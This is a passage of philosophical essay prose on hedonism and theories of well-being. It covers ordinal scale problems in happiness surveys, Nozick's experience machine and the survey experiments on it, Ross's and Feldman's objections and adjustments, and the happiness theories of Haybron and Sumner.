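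In general, when two groups differ in spread, the more varied group has more people at both extremes, so stretching the top of the scale raises its average relative to the other group's, and stretching the bottom lowers it. Replacing each happiness level *x* with *e*ˣ, for example, stretches the top. If happiness follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the new average is exp(*μ* + *σ*²/2). Suppose one group has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. The first group has the higher average on the original scale, but the second has the higher average on the stretched scale, by about 2.27 to 2.06, even though every individual keeps the same rank and would give the same answer to the survey.

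Bond and Lang (2018) applied this reasoning to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of the findings held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected that hypothesis every time. These tests themselves assumed a particular family of distributions.

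*A Happy Probability* (2024) replies that what matters is how close the scales come to having equal units, since small departures may make no practical difference. To find out, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the points of a 0–10 life-satisfaction scale along a line, so that the gaps matched how they had used the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur then scored the unevenness of the gaps from 0, if all were equal, to 1, if a single gap took up the whole line. The average was about 0.17, and roughly a third of respondents said they had meant the gaps to be equal.

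Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers. About 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign under some rescaling that preserves the order of the answers. If the rescaling can be no more uneven than people's actual use of the scale, the share falls to about 25 per cent, and almost none of the papers' main statistically significant results change sign. This is good evidence that Bond and Lang's most extreme reversals are unlikely in practice.

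It does not fully answer them, because they think happiness can be ranked but has no units. They compare the problem to being unable to agree whether to measure height in centimetres or in the logarithm of centimetres. If they are right, people who place their answers along a line are describing how they use numbers, and there is no further fact about the distances between their feelings. That would be a bigger problem for Bentham than for economists who use the surveys. Economists can sometimes compare medians, because stretching the scale does not change which median is higher, but a sum of pleasures has no meaning without equal units. Kaiser and Lepinteur also set aside whether different people use the scale alike, and most of the surveys they studied ask about satisfaction with life, not momentary pleasure.

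Even if equal units of well-being exist, it is much harder to establish how much of one thing makes up for another than whether each raises or lowers well-being. Using a survey of over 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculate how much extra income would make up for the loss of well-being associated with unemployment. If the gaps between points on the survey's scale are equal, someone on the median income would need about $226,000 a year. If the gaps are uneven to a plausible degree, the figure could be anywhere from about $186,000 to $312,000. The ranking of Ines and Tomas similarly depends on how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain.

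## The experience machine and the case against hedonism

Critics of hedonism use some cases against the claim that only pleasure is good in itself, and others against the claim that all pleasure is good in itself. A few cases, such as false friendship, can be used against either claim. Someone who thinks that enjoying a false friendship is worth less than enjoying a real one denies that only pleasure is good in itself, and if they think that enjoying the false one is worth nothing, they also deny that all pleasure is.

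### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against the claim that only pleasure is good in itself is a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could stimulate their brains so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while they were really floating in a tank. Customers choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. While inside, they believe everything is really happening. Other people can use machines too, so customers don't have to stay outside to look after them. In a second version, from 1989, friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and people enter for life and don't remember doing so.

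Nozick thought we would refuse, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, only an "indeterminate blob". Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined two better machines, a transformation machine that would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be and a result machine that would produce whatever results in the world we would have produced ourselves. He thought these would still be unsatisfactory because they would live our lives for us.

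As an argument about well-being, this comes to:

1. A life in the machine could contain more pleasure and less pain than a real life.
2. If only pleasure is good for people in itself, the life in the machine would then be better for them.
3. Most reasonable people would refuse it, even leaving aside their responsibilities to others.
4. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
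5. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
6. So pleasure is not the only thing good for people in itself.

The argument has to appeal to the best explanation because what most people value isn't necessarily valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives the example of wealth, which most people value, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't necessarily mistaken.

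### Refusing the machine and judging it worse

A father might refuse the machine because he can't bear to leave his son. Someone else might find the machine creepy, or suspect that it will break down. None of them has to believe that life in the machine would be worse for the person living it. Conversely, someone in constant pain might accept the machine while agreeing that life in it falls well short of the best life. Nozick anticipated this second case by asking whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tie for best, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture.

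Nozick also denied that reality is good for us merely because we want it. He thought we want a connection to reality because it is important, and that it would be important even if we didn't want it. Desire theorists disagree, and can say that the machine is bad for most people, who want their friends and achievements to be real, but good for the minority who don't care. So even if the thought experiment refutes hedonism, it doesn't show which rival theory is right.

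Some hedonists have tried to explain the refusals without giving up their theory. Matthew Silverstein suggested in 2000 that people want to stay in touch with reality only because pleasure has shaped all their desires. But this depends on psychological hedonism, and people who knowingly turn down the more pleasant life seem to be counterexamples to it. Ben Bramble and Christopher Belshaw question whether a person would survive being plugged in. Belshaw observes that an ordinary person who suddenly found himself rivalling Proust would think it odd, so the machine would have to alter his mind drastically to keep him convinced. The Internet Encyclopedia treats this as a refusal to accept the terms of the thought experiment. That is fair, but the machine could also easily avoid the difficulty by supplying an ordinary life.

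### Two lives that feel the same

Eden Lin, in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016), recommends dropping the question of what anyone would choose. He compares two lives with exactly the same experiences, one real and the other spent in a machine. Both lives contain the same pleasures and pains, so a hedonist about well-being must say that they are equally good for the people who live them. If the real life is better, something besides pleasure is good for people. Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, uses a similar pair of lives and accepts that hedonism conflicts with most people's intuitions about them.

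People can be deceived in this way without a machine. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Nozick gives a similar example in his 1989 discussion and asks whether we would want such a life for our children. Nozick points out that the deceived person wants to be loved, not just to take pleasure in being loved, and that he takes pleasure in it because he thinks he is loved.

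Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that a real life of writing and discovery does good for other people, so readers may prefer it on moral grounds and mistake that preference for a judgement about well-being. The reply works against Crisp's example, in which the real person makes important scientific discoveries. It works less well against Kagan's example of the deceived businessman. Even if his company did just as much good as it would have if his family had loved him, many people will still think that his life went worse for him.

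Another reply concerns what the Internet Encyclopedia calls the freebie problem. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that contact with reality is worth 10 extra units of value. If two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one sacrifices no pleasure and has an expected gain of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units, so even a fairly confident hedonist should choose it. This explains why a hedonist might *choose* the real life, but not why so many people judge it *better*, since someone who is 95 per cent sure of hedonism should say that the two lives are probably equally good.

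Two lives can also contain the same total pleasure but feel different, as when one improves and the other declines. Nozick thinks most of us would give up a little happiness, though perhaps not a great deal, to have the improving life. A hedonist can answer this objection more easily, since she can say that the order of pleasures matters, rather than simply adding them up, and still count only pleasure and pain.

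### Testing the machine on students

Until about 2010, most philosophers assumed that people would refuse the experience machine and that they would do so because they care about reality. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) distinguish experiments that challenge the first assumption from those that challenge the second.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, challenged the explanation. He reversed the choice, as Adam Kolber had suggested in 1994, by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all their lives by mistake. They could stay or return to reality. Each group of 24 students heard a different description of their real lives. In the group told that they were in a maximum-security prison, only 3 students wanted to leave the machine. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent wanted to leave in the group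 told nothing about their real lives, and 50 per cent in the group told that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

De Brigard explains the responses by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He argues that people who mainly wanted contact with reality would want it whether they started inside the machine or outside. The prison version is weak evidence of this bias, because someone can value reality a good deal and still not want to go to prison for it. The Monaco version is stronger evidence, because leaving the machine would apparently bring both wealth and reality, yet half the students chose to stay, so something other than pleasure or reality was influencing them. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may be averse to risk.

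Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original version, 66 chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons the scenario was meant to exclude, such as a possible malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities, or that leaving the machine every two years would be depressing. Weijers also counted students who called the machine unnatural as having overactive imaginations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

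Weijers then tried to remove these distractions. In his final scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Students were asked which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else. This time 54.5 per cent favoured the machine, or 42 of the 77 participants Weijers mentions in a note. (Some accounts give the sample as 82, but no whole number out of 82 rounds to 54.5 per cent.) Weijers concludes that the scenario provides no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

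### How much status quo bias explains

Status quo bias explains only part of the rise in support for the machine from 16 per cent to about 55 per cent. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the rise into three steps. Removing irrelevant features from Nozick's scenario raised support by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change purely corrected for status quo bias. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their present lives, so the bias could account for as much as 24 points. That is a large effect, but most of the people who refused Nozick's machine must have had other reasons.

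Some of what looks like bias may also be concern for particular people. The philosopher Basil Smith complained that De Brigard's groups were small, that his report said little about procedure, and that his scenarios treated relationships differently from Nozick's. Someone who leaves the machine for Monaco loses everyone she has known, and it isn't obviously irrational to mind this. Weijers tested the point about relationships in 2018. He asked 140 American adults whether they should enter a personal machine, in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42 per cent said yes. When he told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so that they would never see them again either way, 68 per cent said yes. So contact with reality seems to appeal to people largely because other people are part of it. That is still a problem for hedonists, since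 the machine offered "enhanced versions" of their friends and relatives.

In *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, Smith (2012) also makes a more general objection to surveys of this kind. He argues that students filling in a form feel none of the confusion and fear that a real offer would cause, and that they answer as the people they would like to be. He ran nine tests in three countries, telling participants to imagine really facing the decision, and got results opposite to De Brigard's, but he doesn't think we should trust his results either. In *We Can Test the Experience Machine*, Weijers (2012) replies that the aim is to find out what people think is best for them, not to predict what they would do in a panic, so calm answers are an advantage. He adds that philosophers reading Nozick in their offices aren't frightened either. Weijers's argument is stronger as far as well-being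 is concerned, but it means we can learn little from the surveys about what people would do if such machines went on sale.

A bigger problem with using Boris to defend hedonism is that his life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone can favour the machine for Boris and still think that reality has value, as long as she thinks the extra pleasure outweighs it. Suppose a real life has 40 units of value from pleasure and 20 from being real, while a life in the machine has 100 from pleasure. The life in the machine is better, even though hedonism is false. On this reading, the 55 per cent who chose the machine could hold either view, but the choice of the 45 per cent who preferred reality despite the loss of pleasure is evidence against hedonism.

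Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 said that he should choose real life. Seven of the other eight seem to have ticked the wrong box or assumed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the study as badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself. Those explanations also make it less likely that people chose reality only because Boris would lose no happiness by it.

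People's answers also depend on the technology. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29 per cent of people would accept a machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. The pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world, so the difference is what one would expect if people value contact with reality. But it might equally be because pills are familiar and experience machines are not.

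Most of these participants were students or online workers in English-speaking countries. One exception is a 2021 study by Inglis at a Chinese university. She described a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of participants called it a good future that we should want to achieve. This suggests that resistance to such machines isn't confined to the West. But she asked about the future of the world, not one person's well-being, and some participants may have pictured the pleasure as boring or disgusting.

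| Study | Choice | Share favouring the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2013 | Nozick's machine, for oneself | 16% of 79 |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 87% of 24 |
| De Brigard | Stay, or return to an unknown reality | 46% of 24 |
| De Brigard | Stay, or be rich in Monaco | 50% of 24 |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 55% of 77 |
| Rowland | Boris, with both lives equally happy | 10% of 81 |
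| Weijers, 2018 | A personal machine, for oneself | 42% of 140 |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 68% of 101 |
| Hindriks and Douven | A machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill | 53% |

Status quo bias therefore weakens the argument from refusal considerably, since refusals vary so much with the wording that nobody can assume they come from a concern for reality. It weakens Lin's argument much less, because neither of his two lives is anyone's present life and comparing them doesn't require anyone to give anything up. A hedonist can still say that the intuition about them comes from evolution or habit, but that is a general doubt about intuitions and doesn't depend on these experiments.

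### Ross's two worlds

The experience machine concerns what is good for a person, but hedonism can also be a view about what makes a world good. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross compared a world where the virtuous are happy with one where the vicious are. In a simple version, each world contains one kind person and one cruel person. The kind person has 10 units of pleasure and the cruel person 10 units of pain in the just world, and these are swapped in the unjust world. Each world has a net total of 0, so a hedonist about impersonal value must call them equally good. Ross thought the just world was plainly better, and concluded that it is a further good when pleasure goes to those who deserve it.

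A hedonist may answer that rewarding kindness encourages more of it, which leads to more pleasure later. That is a good reason to reward kind people in real life, but Ross's two worlds contain the same total pleasure, including all later consequences. The hedonist therefore has to say that our sense of justice is useful, but that we wrongly apply it to a case where it has no use. People who think that nobody deserves to suffer may find this easy to accept. They might dislike both worlds equally, because each contains someone in pain.

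The case is also harder to resist when it involves only pleasure. If one dose of pleasure could go either to a nurse or to the man who tortured her patients, few people would be content to toss a coin. People can think the nurse should get it without wanting anyone to suffer.

### Cruel, mistaken and undeserved pleasures

Ross also doubted that all pleasure is good. He held that a pleasure is good unless something about it prevents this, such as the person not deserving it or the pleasure expressing a bad disposition like cruelty. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher, went further in the same year. He thought that when someone takes pleasure in another person's undeserved misfortunes, this state of mind is bad *because* it is pleasant.

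We can test Broad's claim by comparing two torturers who cause exactly the same suffering. One enjoys his work and the other is bored by it. A hedonist about impersonal value must say that the world with the happy torturer is slightly better, but many people think it is worse. The hedonist can explain part of their reaction by saying that people who enjoy cruelty usually go on to commit more of it, while a bored torturer may quit.

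J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, tried to remove that association. He imagined a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes that others are being tortured and is delighted by the thought. Smart thought it better for this sadist to be delighted than sad, since there is nobody he could harm. Those who agree can conclude that sadistic pleasure offends us because of its connection with real victims. Anyone who still thinks the delight is worthless has a counterexample to the "all" claim. Hedonists about well-being need only say that the delight is good for the sadist.

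The usual example of a mistaken pleasure comes from Plato's *Philebus*, which is much older than the experience machine. Socrates argues there that some pleasures are false, such as the delight of a man who imagines coming into a fortune that he will never have. Protarchus replies that only the man's belief is false and that he is really pleased. Protarchus is right, but the pleasure might still be worth less than it would be if the belief were true. It would be extreme to call it worthless. Children who believe in Father Christmas seem better off for their excitement on Christmas Eve, even though their belief is false. So deception is a stronger reason to deny that only pleasure matters than to deny that all pleasure is good.

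### Feldman's adjustments

Fred Feldman, who regards pleasure as an attitude, thinks that hedonists can accept many of these objections by changing how much each pleasure counts. A pleasure of this kind is always about something, so one can ask whether that thing is real and whether it is worth enjoying. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) and earlier papers he describes three adjustments:

- **Truth.** Pleasure counts for more when a person is pleased about something that is really the case. Pleasure in an imaginary friendship counts for less.
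- **Desert.** Pleasure counts for more when the person deserves it and for less when he doesn't. Pain is worse when it comes to someone who deserved pleasure.
- **Worthiness.** Pleasure counts for more when its object deserves to be enjoyed, as a beautiful landscape does, and for little or nothing when its object is something like another person's agony.

Suppose we adjust Ross's case for desert by multiplying the kind person's pleasures and pains by 1.5 and the cruel person's by 0.5. The just world then scores 15 − 5 = 10 and the unjust world 5 − 15 = −10. Adjusting for truth can also change how individual lives rank. Suppose 30 of Ines's 90 weekly units of pleasure come from believing that her customers love her food, but a rich uncle is secretly paying them to come. If those 30 units count for half, her net score falls from 50 to 35, the same as Tomas's.

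The weights are hard to set. If false pleasures count for a tenth as much as true ones, a machine that supplies more than ten times as much pleasure as a real life still gives the better life. Setting the weight at zero prevents this, but makes the children's excitement on Christmas Eve worthless. It is also unclear whether pains based on false beliefs should count for less. A mother who wrongly believes that her daughter has died suffers just as much as if it were true, and it would be absurd to count only a tenth of her grief. But if falsehood reduces the value of pleasures and doesn't affect how much pains count, defenders of the theory must explain why the two differ.

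Adjusting for truth also misses some of what Nozick cared about. On Feldman's account, someone enjoying a sensation of warmth is pleased to be feeling warm, and they really are feeling warm whether the warmth comes from the sun or from an electrode. The adjustment therefore takes nothing away from the value of a lifetime of sunbathing in the machine. That may be right, if the same sunbathing would be worth no more on a real beach. But anyone who rejects the machine because its users never *do* anything will want a further adjustment.

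### Whether an adjusted theory is still hedonism

Feldman can still call himself a hedonist because, on all these theories, a life without pleasure contains nothing good. Truth and desert have no value by themselves and only affect how much a pleasure is worth, much as intensity and duration do for Bentham.

But truth, unlike intensity and duration, is not a feature of the pleasure. The contented businessman and his deceived counterpart have exactly the same pleasures for the same length of time, yet the adjustment for truth makes one life better than the other. Hedonists deny that this is possible when they say that only pleasure is good in itself. If undeserved or unworthy pleasures can count for nothing, the adjusted theory also gives up the claim that all pleasure is good. It keeps only the claim that nothing is good without pleasure, which many of hedonism's critics could accept. Someone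 who thinks the good life consists in enjoying real friendship and real knowledge might rank lives much as Feldman does.

Most of the arguments for hedonism also don't support the adjusted theories. Bramble's argument that nothing can benefit people without affecting their experience would rule out the adjustment for truth, since the businessman's experience is the same whether or not his family loves him. The appeal to simplicity is weaker too, because applying the adjustment for worthiness requires knowing which things deserve to be enjoyed and how much. A complete answer would closely resemble the lists of goods that hedonists had hoped to do without. Feldman's theories may be better than simple hedonism, but if so, it is largely because they take account of truth and worthiness, which simple hedonism ignores.

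### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 77 per cent of the 1,642 who answered said or leaned towards no, 13 per cent said or leaned towards yes, and 10 per cent gave some other answer. Another question asked which theory of well-being they favoured, and 967 answered:

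| Theory of well-being | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Objective list | 53% |
| Desire satisfaction | 19% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 13% |
| Other | 25% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because respondents could choose more than one answer. "Experientialism" also covers theories on which experiences other than pleasure are good, so the share of strict hedonists is probably smaller than 13 per cent.

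In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers, who organised the survey, wonder whether they should have asked if it is *rational* to enter the machine. They kept "would you enter?" because it was Nozick's original question, and left respondents to fill in the details. The answers therefore don't show how many philosophers think life in the machine would be worse for them, and how many would refuse for the sake of their families.

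Philosophers' answers about the experience machine may be no more reliable than other people's. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) tested philosophers on several versions of the thought experiment and found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's. One philosopher who refused to enter the machine said it was because his girlfriend would be sad.

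## Happiness as a lasting state of mind

Someone can reject hedonism and still think that a good life consists in a state of mind that lasts for months or years, not just moments. People usually call such a state happiness, but they use that word for a surplus of pleasure over pain, a good emotional condition, satisfaction with one's life, or a life that goes well.

Only the last sense involves a value judgement. Two people can agree about everything Genghis Khan thought and felt and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants and the other thinks a life spent doing evil is a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and warns that people often argue about happiness while using the word in different senses. If a psychologist defines happiness as life satisfaction, pointing out that achievement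 matters too is no objection, because the psychologist has made no claim about what makes a life good.

Ordinary speakers may not separate these senses neatly. In 2011 Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe reported that people were less willing to call a woman happy when she felt good about a shallow life of parties than when she felt equally good about a life with her children. When she felt bad, how she lived made little difference to whether people called her unhappy. In 2017 Phillips and other colleagues found that moral judgements had a similar influence even on academics who study happiness. This influence didn't seem to come from a suspicion that immoral people secretly feel worse.

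Rodrigo Díaz and Kevin Reuter replied in 2021 that the effect isn't specific to happiness or morality. In their experiments, people were reluctant to apply emotion words whenever a feeling didn't fit the situation. Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron later found that for about two thirds of their participants, whether someone was "happy" didn't depend on conditions outside the person's mind. Judgments about whether someone was "doing well" or had "a good life" depended more on such conditions. Most people therefore seem to have a purely psychological concept of happiness, though some also use the word to express approval. Neither usage shows whether the state of mind is good in itself.

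### Moods and the pleasures that leave them alone

*Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect* (Haybron 2022) identifies happiness with a person's moods and emotions, and her tendency to fall into certain moods. Many pleasures make no difference to happiness in this sense. Someone can enjoy a cracker, approve of a pretty house as she walks past, or have intense but emotionless sex without becoming happier. Similarly, a hangnail hurts but doesn't make anyone unhappy. Haybron calls such feelings peripheral. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus relied on a similar distinction when he allowed people to groan at a headache, but not "in the centre of your being".

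Haybron calls moods and emotions central, meaning that they change how a person responds to other things. An anxious person, for example, notices threats sooner, is frightened more easily and enjoys herself less. Even a feeling as intense as an orgasm can be peripheral if it doesn't have this kind of effect.

Haybron illustrates the difference between passing pleasures and lasting states of mind with a robot that guards a warehouse. When it finds a cockroach, it zaps it and carries on as before. When it detects a burglar, it goes on high alert and for some time treats even small anomalies as threats. After several break-ins in a few weeks, it also becomes quicker to go on high alert, and it remains so on nights when nothing happens. Enjoying a cracker is like the robot's response to the cockroach, a mood is like high alert, and a tendency towards certain moods is like the robot's increased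 readiness to go on alert. A happy person is mostly in good moods and disposed to stay in them.

On this view, happiness is a condition, like health or the state of a car's engine. An engine that knocks because of bad fuel may be in excellent condition, while one that is prone to knocking is not, even when it runs smoothly. Haybron concludes that identifying happiness with a series of pleasant experiences is a category mistake, because a series of events is not a condition. This is an objection to hedonism about what happiness is, so hedonists about value can accept it and reply that pleasure, not happiness, makes a life good.

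Haybron distinguishes three dimensions of a person's emotional condition:

- Attunement is being at home in one's circumstances, which includes tranquillity, confidence and a feeling of openness. Tranquillity is close to Epicurus's *ataraxia*, but for Haybron it is only part of happiness.
- Engagement is vitality, or absorption in what one is doing.
- Endorsement is joy or cheerfulness, as opposed to sadness.

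Daniel Haybron thinks attunement, engagement and endorsement respond to how secure people are, what opportunities they have and how well they are succeeding. A review of his 2008 book *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he associates attunement with the Stoics, engagement with Aristotle and the cult of Dionysus, and endorsement with Democritus.

The three dimensions make it harder to rank the invented lives. Ines, the anxious cook, has plenty of engagement but little attunement, while Tomas, the car-park attendant, has plenty of attunement but little engagement. He is happier than she is only if his calm outweighs her vitality, so anyone who ranks them must decide how much vitality a given amount of calm outweighs.

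Rossi (2018) accepts much of Haybron's theory but would include sensory pleasures, which he considers similar enough to emotions, and leave out tendencies towards moods. Haybron defends including the tendencies by pointing out that nobody thinks a depressed man has recovered just because he is in a good mood. He grants that someone with an anxiety disorder who feels relaxed after a massage has a fragile kind of happiness, and that actual moods count for more than tendencies. The depression example is persuasive, but it is less clear that a cheerful man is any less happy just because he would easily become gloomy.

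### Satisfaction, informed and autonomous

The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) points out that hedonism is based on feelings and desire theory on wants, which leaves room for a theory of well-being based on people's judgements of their own lives. Life-satisfaction theories let people assess their lives by their own priorities, as the suffering artist did.

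The philosopher Wayne Sumner reached a theory of this kind by way of hedonism. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner (1992) recalls that his leg muscles were "shrieking" after his first marathon, but that he would have felt cheated without the pain because it reminded him of his achievement. He also cites a sculptor with breast cancer who suffered not only from severe pain but also from being confined to bed and from the treatment's effects on her face and hair. He infers that suffering, rather than the sensation of pain, makes a life go worse, and that suffering is a person's response to her whole situation. Similarly, he thinks enjoyment in a broad sense makes a life go better. But people also care whether the things they enjoy are real, so he concludes that happiness is being satisfied or fulfilled by the conditions of one's life, not just having agreeable experiences.

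In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Sumner identified well-being with *authentic* happiness. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, sets out its two requirements:

- The person must be informed. Her satisfaction must not depend on false beliefs about parts of her life that clearly matter to her. She knows enough when no further information would change her verdict.
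- The person must be autonomous. Her standards must not be the product of such things as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

Sumner lets Kagan's deceived businessman judge how well his own life went. It went well if, after learning the truth, he would still call it a great life, but not if he would call it a farce. But he might give one verdict at 50 and the other at 70, and be informed and autonomous both times. Petersen objects that Sumner doesn't explain which verdict counts. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead to an extreme form of subjectivism.

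Petersen also imagines a stranger who holds a gun to your head, counts to ten and then walks away. The gun is a toy, so your terror depends on a false belief. If false beliefs stop misery from counting, as well as satisfaction, those ten seconds do not make your life worse, which is hard to believe. Sumner could apply the information requirement only to satisfaction, but he would then face Feldman's difficulty over mistaken grief.

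### Three hard cases

A depressed man might enjoy his coffee, hot shower and crossword every day and feel flat more than wretched the rest of the time, so that he has more pleasure than pain. If happiness is a surplus of pleasure, he is happy. A hedonist can rightly reply that few depressed people have a surplus, because depression usually dulls such pleasures and is itself unpleasant. But a small surplus still wouldn't show that this man is happy. Haybron's theory explains why, since none of these pleasures lifts his mood. On a life-satisfaction theory, the answer depends on what he thinks of his life.

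The second case is a woman who grew up in poverty and whose parents taught her to expect nothing better. She has few comforts and no say in how she lives, but she is content. All the psychological theories can count her as happy. Sumner denies that she is doing well, because people like her "have never had the opportunity to form their own values". This seems right when someone has been indoctrinated. But someone might also lower her standards on her own, perhaps because hoping for more was too painful, and it is less clear that she fails the autonomy test. Sumner doesn't give a full account of autonomy. Even if we set the contented woman's verdict aside, we still don't know how well her life is going.

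How common such cases are depends on how far people adapt to changes in their lives. Early research suggested that people who won the lottery or became disabled soon returned to roughly their previous level of happiness. Twin studies put the heritability of subjective well-being at about 0.5, and some researchers concluded that each person has a fixed "set point". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now think those claims went too far, because disability and other changes can have large and lasting effects on happiness. High heritability doesn't prevent change, since height is more heritable than happiness and the average height of Dutch men has still risen by about eight inches in 150 years.

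Even partial adaptation is a problem for anyone who equates happiness with well-being. Haybron sees no reason why moods should keep responding to conditions that no longer affect what a person does. He accepts that a partner's death, a failed career or an unjust society might still make someone's life worse after the distress has gone.

The third case is someone whose judgment of her life keeps changing. In 1999 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack reviewed research suggesting that people form judgments of their lives when asked, and that sunny weather or finding a dime can noticeably raise the satisfaction they report. The effect of the weather, at least, now looks doubtful, because in 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found almost no relation between daily weather and life satisfaction in a survey of more than a million Americans.

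Changes in a person's standard of comparison are a bigger problem, because the person need not be making a mistake. Suppose Ruth, the doctor, thinks her life deserves 6 out of 10 by her own priorities. After a funeral she is satisfied, because she counts anything above 4 as good enough, but after a school reunion she requires an 8 and is dissatisfied. She is informed and autonomous both times, so we can't use Sumner's requirements to decide which verdict to accept. Her values may not determine the score of 6 either, if she has no fixed way to weigh her work against her exhaustion. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, since people in one country may be more satisfied than people in another only because their standards are lower.

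| | Surplus of pleasure | Emotional condition | Life satisfaction | Sumner's authentic happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed man with small pleasures | Happy | Unhappy | Depends on his verdict | Depends on his verdict, if informed and autonomous |
| Woman content with deprivation | Happy, if her days are pleasant enough | Happy, if she is really at ease | Happy | Not authentically happy |
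| Ruth, after the funeral and then the reunion | No change, unless her feelings change | No change, unless her mood changes | Happy, then not | Happy, then not |

### Whether happiness is good in itself

A hedonist can accept Haybron's account of happiness and say that happiness is good because it feels good and leads to more good feelings. We can test this by comparing two women who have exactly the same experiences throughout their lives. One has a steady temperament, while the other would have become gloomy at the first real setback but never had one. On Haybron's theory the steady woman was happier, yet it is hard to see how her life went better. The tendency to stay in a good mood therefore seems valuable mainly because it prevents bad moods.

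Haybron (2008) gives a different reason to value happiness in *Happiness, the self and human flourishing*. He argues that a person's emotional condition has a special connection to her self, so being authentically happy is part of fulfilling her nature. Its value then doesn't depend on her wanting it. The argument assumes that moods belong to the self in a way that the taste of a cracker does not. But people say that someone who is depressed "isn't herself", so some moods may be no more part of the self than a headache is. Haybron thinks well-being also includes success in what one values, so a ruined career can harm someone even after she has stopped grieving over it.

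He also argues that happiness is a good proxy for well-being and is easier to observe. If a friend who normally shrugs off small annoyances loses her temper over one, you can guess that something is wrong in her life without keeping a record of her feelings. But a proxy needn't be valuable in itself. If we discover that a happy man's wife and friends secretly hate him, we stop thinking that he is doing well, but we can still think that he is happy.

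Sumner makes the strongest claim for happiness, that well-being consists in authentic happiness. This is hard to reconcile with Ruth's changing verdicts, since her life surely doesn't go better for her just because she has been to a funeral. More plausibly, happiness is one good among others. It is less certain how much of its value goes beyond the way it feels, because the comparison of the two women suggests that part of its value lies in the feeling itself.

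### What money buys

What researchers find also depends on which sense of "happiness" they choose. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. They also answered yes or no to whether they had felt such things as enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. Higher incomes were associated with higher life ratings at every income level, but with better feelings only up to about $75,000 a year.

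The two measures also differed on other circumstances. The table compares some of these with the effect of a high income (at least $4,000 a month), which Kahneman and Deaton treat as roughly a fourfold increase. A figure of −1 means the circumstance is associated with as much harm as a high income is with benefit.

| | Positive feelings yesterday | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Having a college degree | 0.03 | 0.48 |
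| Caring for an adult | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Having a headache | −4.45 | −0.78 |
| Spending the day alone | −7.13 | −0.75 |

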